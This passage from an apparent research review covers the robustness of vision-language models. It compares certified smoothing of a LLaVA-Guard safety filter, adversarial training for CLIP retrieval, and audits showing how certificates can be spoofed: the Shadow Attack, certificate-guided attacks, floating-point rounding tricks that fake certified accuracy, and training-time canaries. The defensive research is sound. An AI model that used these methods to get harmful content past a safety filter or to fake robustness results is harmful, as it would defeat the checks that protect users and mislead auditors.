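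Appended tokens are easier to defend against than changes elsewhere in the text. If the attacker can change tokens anywhere, the defence has to add noise to the whole text, which destroys much of its meaning. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed filter then recognised only 34% of the unsafe pairs, compared with 94% when the noise affected only the appended part. The average certified budget for changes anywhere in the text was 0.33 tokens, so in at least two thirds of the cases the defence could not certify robustness to even one changed token.

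When β is 1, the defence replaces every appended token with a random one, so the attacker's choice of words hardly matters. The average certified budget was eight tokens, the largest tested. But only 41% of examples were certifiable, compared with 71% at β = 0.25, probably because random text sometimes misleads the filter too.

Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert-style sampling on 100 flagged memes. Keeping half of each input reduced the average share of unsafe votes from 1.00 to 0.12, and no meme passed the threshold for certification. That threshold can't be the one they used for hybrid smoothing, which is far below 0.12. Even so, most of the memes probably couldn't be certified this way. When half the elements are kept, altering one can lower the share of unsafe votes by up to 0.5, which is more than the average share of 0.12. When 5% are kept, altering one can lower it by up to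 0.05, and the average share was 0.018. The comparison also disadvantages MMCert because its developers train the model on sampled inputs, and LLaVA-Guard had no such training.

### A threshold of one in 22,000

These certificates depend on an unusually low threshold. The smoothed filter flags a pair if the share of unsafe votes exceeds τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. With a majority threshold and β = 0.25, the filter couldn't certify against even one swapped token, because the guaranteed share is never much more than βᵈ, which is 0.25 for one token. In the blanking example with β = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the low threshold allows an image radius of 2.66 with one swapped token and 3.12 with none. The low threshold adds 3.9σ to every image-only radius compared with a majority vote.

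The number of tokens that can be certified is still small. Even with 10,000 unanimous votes, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99954 at the error probability of 0.01 that Delattre and colleagues use. With β = 0.25, this bound certifies at most five tokens, which fits their finding that almost nothing can be certified at five or more tokens.

Delattre and colleagues describe the low threshold as conservative. It does let less harmful content through, but it also makes the certificate easier to obtain and causes more false alarms. The filter flags a harmless meme if noise makes even one copy in 20,000 look unsafe. Delattre and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for ordinary harmless inputs, so it isn't clear whether the filter is usable at this setting.

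As in image-only smoothing, sampling can miss unsafe pairs, because an attack within the certified budget may lower the true share of unsafe votes to just above τ. A filter that draws 10,000 copies would then get no unsafe votes about 63% of the time and let the pair through. It would need about 100,000 copies to catch such a pair 99% of the time. Processing 10,000 copies with image noise alone took about 156 seconds on an H100 processor, so 100,000 would take about 26 minutes. The full hybrid certificate, which covers several token budgets, took about 500 seconds with 10,000 copies. A quicker version took 44 seconds but lowered the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55.

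Delattre and colleagues tested hybrid smoothing with a joint adaptive attack, which is rare for a defence of this kind. On 20 examples, they alternated gradient-guided changes to the appended tokens with PGD steps on the image. The attack maximized the smoothed filter's share of safe votes, which is the right objective.

| Attack budget | Safe votes |
|---|---|
| Certified tokens and certified radius | 74% |
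| Same tokens, three times the radius | 77% |
| Four more tokens, certified radius | 90% |

(The paper describes these figures as the share of trials that crossed the threshold, but in that case the attack would have broken most of the certificates. They make sense only as average shares of votes.)

No certificate failed, as the theorem guarantees. But the attack still raised the share of safe votes substantially within the certified budget. At β = 0.25, an example certified for even one token must start with fewer than 25% safe votes, yet a majority-vote filter would typically have let these pairs through after the attack. The results beyond the certified budget are weak evidence of extra robustness, because the attack ran for only 20 iterations.

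### Adversarial training for retrieval

Adversarial training can include text changes by adding them to the inner maximization. Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2026), in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, do this for retrieval, where a model finds the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Their method, MAT (multimodal adversarial training), approximates

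$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,s)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;s'\in N(s)}L_\theta(x+\delta,\,s')\right]$$

where s is the caption and N(s) contains the versions of it with one token replaced. The budget for the image is 2/255. Each training step on CLIP works as follows:

1. BERT-Attack, a method that uses a language model to suggest plausible substitutes, replaces one token so that the caption's vector moves away from the image's.
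2. Two PGD steps change the image to move its vector away from that of the altered caption.
3. The optimizer updates both encoders so that altered images match their altered captions.

Attacking the image and text in turn saves a lot of computation. Using CLIP's full training loss for both attacks would have made each training step 52 times slower.

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a method closely related to MAT that appeared slightly earlier, although Waseda and colleagues present MAT as the first defence of its kind. Zhou, Bai and colleagues also trained CLIP on altered images and texts, and tested it on 15 datasets against image, text and joint attacks.

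The figures below show how often CLIP ranked a correct caption first for Flickr30k images. Co-Attack and SGA change the image and one token of the text. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) introduced SGA, which uses several images and captions together.

| Training | No attack | Image attack | Text attack | Co-Attack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1% | 11.9% | 75.4% | 11.0% | 0.6% |
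| FARE | 75.9% | 69.7% | 53.2% | 41.8% | 27.1% |
| TeCoA, adapted to retrieval | 83.1% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 52.9% | 27.5% |
| MAT | 83.7% | 77.4% | 72.2% | 56.9% | 37.5% |
| MAT with extra human captions | 85.7% | 82.0% | 77.6% | 63.3% | 45.6% |

FARE loses 6 points under the image attack, but 34 under Co-Attack and 49 under SGA. The image attack alone therefore greatly overstates FARE's robustness in retrieval. Co-Attack and SGA are both allowed to change one token, so some of the difference between them comes from SGA's better search.

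The adapted TeCoA is the best baseline for judging the effect of MAT's text perturbations, because it also trains both encoders but perturbs only the images. MAT matches it under the image attack and leads by 10 points under SGA. The pattern is similar on COCO, where MAT scores 17.7% under SGA and the adapted TeCoA scores 9.6%, though both scores are low.

Most of that gain doesn't seem to require adversarial text. When Waseda and colleagues replaced BERT-Attack with random word edits, CLIP still scored 35.5% under SGA on Flickr30k, only 2 points less than MAT, and training took 41% of the time. Exposure to varied text is apparently enough when the attack can change only one token.

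The extra captions help for a similar reason. Flickr30k has five human captions per image, and the basic version of MAT uses only one. Waseda and colleagues attribute the improvement to modelling the many ways people can describe the same picture. In a controlled test on COCO, however, most of the improvement came from having more data. Adding altered images and human captions as ordinary pairs raised the score under SGA from 10.8% to 15.5%, and pairing every image with several captions raised it only to 16.3%.

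MAT helps less when the user supplies no text. Under attack, BLIP, a model that captions images, had a CIDEr score of 77.8 with FARE, 74.4 with MAT, and 83.6 with MAT and extra captions.

The tests include joint attacks, but none designed specifically for MAT. Waseda and colleagues use the standard form of SGA, which was built to produce examples that also fool other models. Much like the attack used in MAT's training, SGA lowers the similarity between an image and its caption. The paper doesn't report longer runs or an attack that directly optimizes the ranking of captions. Such an attack would be easy to build because MAT adds no noise or detector, and it could well lower the 37.5% further.

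### Hardening CLIP's text encoder

FARE protects only CLIP's vision encoder. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, apply the same idea to the text encoder with a method called LEAF. For a sentence s and an altered version s′, training lowers

$$\max_{s'}\;\|\psi(s')-\psi_{\text{Org}}(s)\|_2^2$$

where ψ is the new text encoder and ψ_Org the original. The attacker may insert, delete or replace one character, but may not create a new English word.

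Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid word replacements because these often change the meaning, as 56.5% of one attack's changes did in a study they cite. Changing a character can also turn one word into another, so they exclude changes that do this. Without this rule, CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. The training had probably made the encoder give different words similar vectors, and CLIP relies on differences between class names to classify images.

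The training attack needs two rounds of model runs. It first tries a space at each of 50 random positions in the sentence, then tries 50 random characters at the most damaging position. This takes 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 118 seconds for the stronger attack Charmer. Training with it instead of Charmer lowers robust accuracy by less than half a point.

These results are for CLIP ViT-L/14. The ImageNet attack changes images by up to 2/255. The attack on AG-News, a dataset of news texts to sort by topic, changes one character.

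| Hardened encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Vision only (FARE) | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only (LEAF) | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Hardening both encoders gives nearly the full benefit of hardening each one separately, but every attack in the table changes only one input. In COCO image retrieval, CLIP with both encoders hardened ranked the right image first 40.2% of the time after an attack changed two characters in the caption and left the images clean, compared with 30.7% for ordinary CLIP. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that an attack optimized over both inputs could still succeed and that they did not study one. FARE's losses under SGA are a good reason not to infer joint robustness from separate tests.

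LEAF hardens CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't use, so it doesn't protect LLaVA's text input. The hardened encoder is useful for image search, content filters that compare vectors, and image generators that encode prompts with CLIP.

### What each method covers

| | MMCert | Hybrid smoothing | MAT | LEAF with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tested | Emotion, or road for each pixel | Safe or unsafe | Mainly image and caption rankings | Class labels and image rankings |
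| Text change | Not tested by its developers | About three appended tokens | One replaced token | One or two characters |
| Image change | A few frames or pixels, altered in any way | ℓ2 distance of 3.8, with one appended token | 2/255 in ℓ∞ | 2/255 in ℓ∞ |
| Evidence for joint changes | Proof | Proof, and an adaptive attack on 20 examples | Two standard joint attacks | None |
| Model runs per query | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

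None of these methods covers paraphrase, which changes far more tokens than any budget in the table allows. Training on several human captions might make MAT less sensitive to wording, but Waseda and colleagues did not test an attacker who paraphrases freely. The proofs also apply only to a fixed set of labels, so none of them covers LLaVA's free-form answers.

No study appears to have tested a joint certificate and multimodal adversarial training on the same model under the same joint budget. The image budgets are close enough for such a test. At 224×224 pixels, MAT's limit of 2/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 3.0, which is within hybrid smoothing's average radius with one appended token. The text budgets are the obstacle, because MAT's attacker replaces a word inside the caption, and hybrid smoothing can't certify that kind of change for most of its test cases. Appended tokens would suit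 both methods better, so a developer could adversarially train LLaVA-Guard on appended tokens and perturbed images, then run the same alternating attack on the trained filter and the smoothed one. The developer would also need to report how often each filter flags harmless memes.

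## Audits that challenge certificates and average scores

Certificates and robust accuracy scores can be correct and still mislead someone deciding whether to trust a model, because a certificate doesn't guarantee that the model's answer is right, and an average score doesn't show how easily the model fails on some images.

### Stable answers can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet make a model secure. Their argument has five steps:

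1. A certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class cannot change.
2. A deployed system computes that distance for whatever image it receives, without knowing the true class.
3. A model can misclassify an adversarial image as steadily as it classifies a clean one correctly.
4. An adversarial image can therefore carry a certificate, so having one doesn't show that the image is clean or the answer right.
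5. People who hear the word "guarantee" may expect protection from attacks in general and neglect other safeguards.

The first four steps are sound. The paper's example is a classifier that ignores the image and gives the same class 75% of the time. At σ = 0.5, every image would get a certified radius of 0.34, no matter how many answers were wrong. Researchers avoid this problem by reporting certified accuracy on labelled test images, but a deployed system has no labels.

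However, a certificate can show that no small attack changed the model's answer, so Cullen, Montague and colleagues go too far when they say that the only reliable information a certification method currently gives is the absence of a certificate. Suppose a received image has a certified radius of 0.6, and the attacker changed the original by less than that. The original then lies inside the radius, so the model would have given it the same answer. The certificate can't rule out larger attacks or show that the model was right about the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate is informative in this way when the attacker's budget is known, but a defender rarely knows the budget.

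The fifth step is a claim about people, but the paper offers no evidence about people who use certified models. It supports the claim by analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies can use in advertising.

### Large changes that keep a certificate

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, had already made adversarial images with certificates. Their Shadow Attack sets no limit on the perturbation's norm and instead penalizes changes that people would notice. For a wrong class ȳ, it looks for the perturbation that solves

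$$\max_{\delta}\; -\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(x+\delta+\eta,\bar y)\big]-\lambda_c C(\delta)-\lambda_{tv}TV(\delta)-\lambda_s D(\delta)$$

The first term makes the wrong class likely on noisy copies of the image (400 in the main tests), which produces a wrong answer with a large radius. The other terms penalize overall colour shifts (C), differences between neighbouring pixels (TV) and differences between the changes to red, green and blue (D). The resulting changes are mostly smooth lightening and darkening. In one example, the smoothed classifier labels a black swan as a hook and certifies that answer.

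The table compares average certified radii for clean images and for images altered by the Shadow Attack.

| Dataset | σ | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

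On CIFAR-10, attacked images tended to have larger certified radii than clean ones, so a system that put more trust in large radii would have favoured the attacked images. On ImageNet, the attacked images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels, but Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, and a fuller search would probably find larger radii. Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier didn't stop the attack on CIFAR-10, where attacked images had an average radius of 0.65 and clean ones 0.60.

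The attack also worked on networks trained with interval bounds. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the larger CIFAR-10 networks assigned a wrong class with a certificate to 33% of attacked images, and the right class with a certificate to only 29% of clean images.

These certificates are all valid. Whenever the model classified the clean image correctly, the perturbation must be larger than the attacked image's certified radius. Ghiasi and colleagues show examples but report no test with viewers, so how often people would miss such a change is less clear.

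### Radii as a guide for the attacker

A certified radius also tells an attacker where not to search. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses this information in two stages:

1. While the model still gives the original class, move the image in the direction that narrows the gap between the top two classes. Make each step long enough to leave the certified region, since no adversarial example can be inside it.
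2. Once the class has changed, compute the certified radius of the adversarial image. Move back towards the original image by slightly less than that radius, which is certain to preserve the wrong class, and repeat.

In the second stage, the attacker can use the guarantee to shrink the perturbation without risking the attack's success. Each pair of figures below compares this certificate-guided attack, listed first, with PGD on smoothed ResNet-18 classifiers.

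| Dataset | σ | Success rate | Median ℓ2 change | Excess over certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% |

On CIFAR-10, knowing the certified radii made the attack's median successful change 10 to 14% smaller at nearly the same success rate. The reductions on ImageNet were 44 and 58%, but each median covers only the images that the given attack broke, and the certificate-guided attack broke far fewer, probably the easier ones. The last column partly corrects for this by comparing each change with the image's own certified radius. By that measure, the certificate-guided attack's advantage at σ = 1.0 is modest. The certificate-guided attack was also about ten times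 faster than PGD on ImageNet.

These results also help show how conservative the certificates are. When the certificate-guided attack succeeded, it typically needed changes of about 1.6 times the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 to 2.6 times on ImageNet, so the nearest adversarial example to those images is usually not far beyond the radius. The gap between the radius and the nearest adversarial example may be wider for the more than one-third of ImageNet images on which the attack failed.

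### When the computed radius is wrong

The two attacks above don't contradict the theorem because they work outside the certified radius. An adversarial image inside the radius would mean that the software, the hardware or the random numbers don't match what the proof assumes, unless it was due to the small statistical error.

The smoothing proof assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show how much this can matter, using a classifier that takes a single colour value x:

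$$F(x)=1 \ \text{ if } \ (x-a)+a=x, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

In exact arithmetic, F would always return 1. On a computer, adding noise to a leaves a rounding pattern that the test detects. With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, nearly all noisy copies of a get class 1, and the procedure certifies a radius of 1.26. But only 46% of noisy copies of the input 0 get class 1, so the smoothed classifier assigns class 0 there, even though that input is 0.82 from a and therefore within the certified radius.

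The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, but rounding may leave almost no overlap. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein can find another image within 2/255 such that a noisy copy of the first has about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. They used this to build a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups. It has 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, even though every one of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company that knew the test images in advance could use the same trick to pass a robustness inspection.

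The remedy is exact sampling. The classifier receives noisy images rounded to whole colour steps, so each value has a limited number of possible outcomes. The software calculates the probability of each outcome to high precision and uses random integers to draw one, which avoids adding rounded noise to a rounded image. In the example above, this lowers the certified radius to 0.6, which is valid.

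The remedy takes almost no extra time if the developer reuses the same noise for every image (9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82), but drawing fresh noise for each image takes 32 seconds. On ordinary smoothed classifiers, exact sampling gave nearly the same certified accuracy as the usual procedure, so published smoothing results are probably close to correct, even though the usual software doesn't strictly prove them.

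Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for rounding failures in models that weren't designed to produce them. Their attack moves an input towards the nearest decision boundary, up to the edge of the computed radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values. They also used adversarial images to check neural-network verifiers. On an ordinary network for MNIST digits, one verifier wrongly certified that no perturbation of the length used in the attack could change the prediction for 1,531 of 9,671 adversarial images. β-CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, made the same mistake for 53 of 2,078 images on a simpler network.

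Most of these violations probably matter little in practice. In one example, the computed radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place. For linear classifiers on MNIST, the attack succeeded on up to 23% of images when ordinary software measured the perturbation, but on at most 0.16% when Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper limit on its length.

They also report success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result. The attack apparently judged success by a simple majority of noisy copies and tried many candidate images, so it could have found apparent failures of the defense by luck.

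Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't reliably solve the problem, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations. Jin and colleagues note that an attack on a specially constructed linear classifier can still work after the radius is reduced by 0.1. Computing the radius with interval arithmetic reduced the success rate of their attacks on random linear classifiers to zero.

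A verifier can also analyse a network that differs from the one in use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added a hidden unit to a digit classifier that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, which switches the network between right and wrong answers. Its accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other, and all ten verifier set-ups tested missed the problem. Another of their networks switched in the same way on one graphics card when the batch grew from one image to ten, but the verifiers caught that one.

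Smoothing is less vulnerable to this trick because it samples the running network's outputs. The developer still has to certify the model with the same numerical precision, hardware and batch size it will use in deployment.

The random numbers used in smoothing are another weak point. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, changed one bit in every 64 in a widely used random number generator. This made smoothing overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81, though the altered generator passed the tests recommended by the US standards agency NIST.

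### What certificates promised, and which practices help

One reply to these criticisms is that a certificate guarantees only that the answer stays constant within a given radius under a given norm. Ghiasi and colleagues themselves call their spoofed certificates "technically correct". Cullen, Montague and colleagues discuss two related replies: that partial protection is still an improvement, and that certification is for now a tool for specialists who understand its limits. They answer that overconfidence can lead users to drop other protections, and that the specialists' customers may not understand those limits.

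The reply is a good defence of the theorem and of certified accuracy on labelled data, but it doesn't justify showing users a radius beside each answer as if the radius measured the chance that the answer is right.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class. Hiding the radius alone isn't enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate it, and the researchers' attack still works with an estimate of σ. Releasing only the class should slow down attackers who have only the model's outputs, but it can't stop a white-box attacker, who can run the certification procedure privately. They leave measuring the benefit to future work. Independent auditors would still need the radii, so restricting access to them is better than withholding them from everyone.

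The useful practices against implementation failures are exact sampling, a trustworthy random number generator, and certification of the software and hardware that will run. Cullen, Montague and colleagues also suggest a shared, openly reviewed code base, modelled on the OpenDP project for privacy software. None of these measures would stop the Shadow Attack, which doesn't depend on faulty software.

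### Mislabelled images as an audit

Average scores raise a different problem. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, argue that robust accuracy hides a model's weakest points. They plant canaries, which are deliberately altered training examples, an idea borrowed from audits of privacy-preserving training. The procedure for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 is:

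1. Train a reference model on the original data. For each training image, find the wrong class with the highest score, and let m(x) be the true class's lead over it.
2. Estimate how small an attack within ε could make that lead:

$$s(x)=m(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

3. Take the 1% of training images with the lowest estimates and replace their true labels with the wrong class from step 1. Leave the pictures unchanged.
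4. Train a new model with the defence under test, and keep only the canaries to which it gives the false label.
5. Run 20 PGD steps within 8/255 to make the model return the true label.

The table compares how often step 5 succeeds with how often an ordinary attack succeeds on correctly classified images. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. TRADES explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness, and MART puts more weight on images the model gets wrong. The smoothing test uses an ℓ2 budget, so its rates aren't comparable with the others.

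| Defence | Canaries given the false label | True label restored | Ordinary attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 67.4% | 91.1% | 36.8% |
| MART | 80.6% | 88.6% | 35.5% |
| TRADES | 98.0% | 64.3% | 38.7% |
| Randomized smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 46.8% | 26.9% | 8.3% |
| Interval-bound training (CROWN-IBP) | 32.8% | 31.7% | 15.3% |

With standard adversarial training, the attack restored the true labels of 61% of the learned canaries with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. Robust accuracy changed little, at 51.3% with the canaries and 49.4% without them.

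The audit violated no certificate, because every restored label under smoothing or interval-bound training required a change larger than the canary's certified radius. Canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images, averaging 0.061 versus 0.449 under smoothing and 0.009 versus 0.046 under interval-bound training, where about 4.6% of canaries had no certified radius. Small radii thus helped identify fragile answers, although the Shadow Attack shows that an adversary can produce wrong answers whose radii are not small.

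### Is the true label easier to restore?

Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation can miss systematic failures. The gap between 91.1% and 36.8% is weak evidence for this, because an ordinary attack has to move the model away from the label that the picture supports, while the canary attack moves it back to that label after training forced it to learn a false one.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and nearly all of them keep their correct labels in this test. The model learns from them to give similar images the true label, so the false label probably holds only in a small region around each canary. Even with a very robust model, a small perturbation might be enough to move a canary out of that region.

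Selecting images near a decision boundary adds to the gap but can't fully explain it. When Jung and Szyller chose both the images and the false labels at random, the attack on TRADES still restored 52% of the true labels, compared with an ordinary success rate of 39%. The 52% is uncertain by about five points because only 88 of these canaries had taken the false label. The remaining gap is consistent with true labels being easier to restore than to remove.

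Two controls would test this. An evaluator could measure how often a change within 8/255 corrects the model's prediction on images that a model trained on normal labels already gets wrong. The evaluator could also attack the canary images in a model trained on their true labels. A high failure rate in the second test would show that these images are weak points that the average hides.

The audit is also a poor way to rank defences. Standard adversarial training looks much worse than TRADES in the table, but the model trained that way learned far fewer of the false labels. As a share of all 500 canaries, the attack restored 61% with standard adversarial training and 63% with TRADES.

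A second version of the audit moves each canary closer to the decision boundary and retrains the model. This raised the restoration rate from 64% to 74% for TRADES and from 27% to 42% for smoothing. The increase is weak evidence about the defence because the audit puts the canaries close to the boundary on purpose.

The gap between the restoration rate and the ordinary success rate varies a lot between models. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer with standard adversarial training had a restoration rate of 64% and an ordinary success rate of 42%. For smoothing on CIFAR-100, the two rates were almost equal, at 12.1% and 11.5%.

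Work by Sun and colleagues better supports the broader concern about averages. They used the size of the gradients on the model's weights to measure how strongly easy and hard images influenced smoothed models on CIFAR-10. Easy images had less than half the influence of hard ones under plain noise training, but more than four times as much under the method with the highest average certified radius in that comparison. They warn that a face recognition model could score well on average while never learning some difficult faces.

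### From small classifiers to multimodal models

All of these studies use image classifiers much smaller than LLaVA, and some use only handwritten digits. The argument that stability doesn't imply correctness applies to any smoothed output, so extending it to multimodal models requires no new experiment. If a smoothed CLIP encoder receives an image that is already adversarial, the certificate certifies the stability of the adversarial embedding. The Shadow Attack could also target CLIP's zero-shot classifier directly, but experiments would be needed to determine whether the altered images look natural at CLIP's resolution.

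Rounding errors matter more in large models, which often run in half precision. Voráček and Hein put these errors at about 10⁻⁴ in half precision, compared with 10⁻⁸ in single precision. Exact sampling should still work, because the proof holds for any base classifier, including one with imprecise arithmetic. It is simplest when the developer adds the noise to the original colour values, before CLIP rescales them.

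The canary audit is harder to transfer. FARE trains without labels, so an auditor would have to plant a false target vector instead of a false label. The auditor could plant false class labels in TeCoA's training data and false answers in the data for adversarial instruction tuning. For LLaVA, however, the auditor would also have to decide which wordings count as restoring the true answer.

Another check takes less compute because it needs no retraining. An evaluator can attack each test image at several budgets, record the smallest budget at which the model fails, and publish the whole distribution. For captions, the evaluator must set a threshold for failure, such as a minimum CIDEr score. The distribution would show whether an average score of 40 comes from uniformly mediocre captions or from a mixture of good and useless ones.
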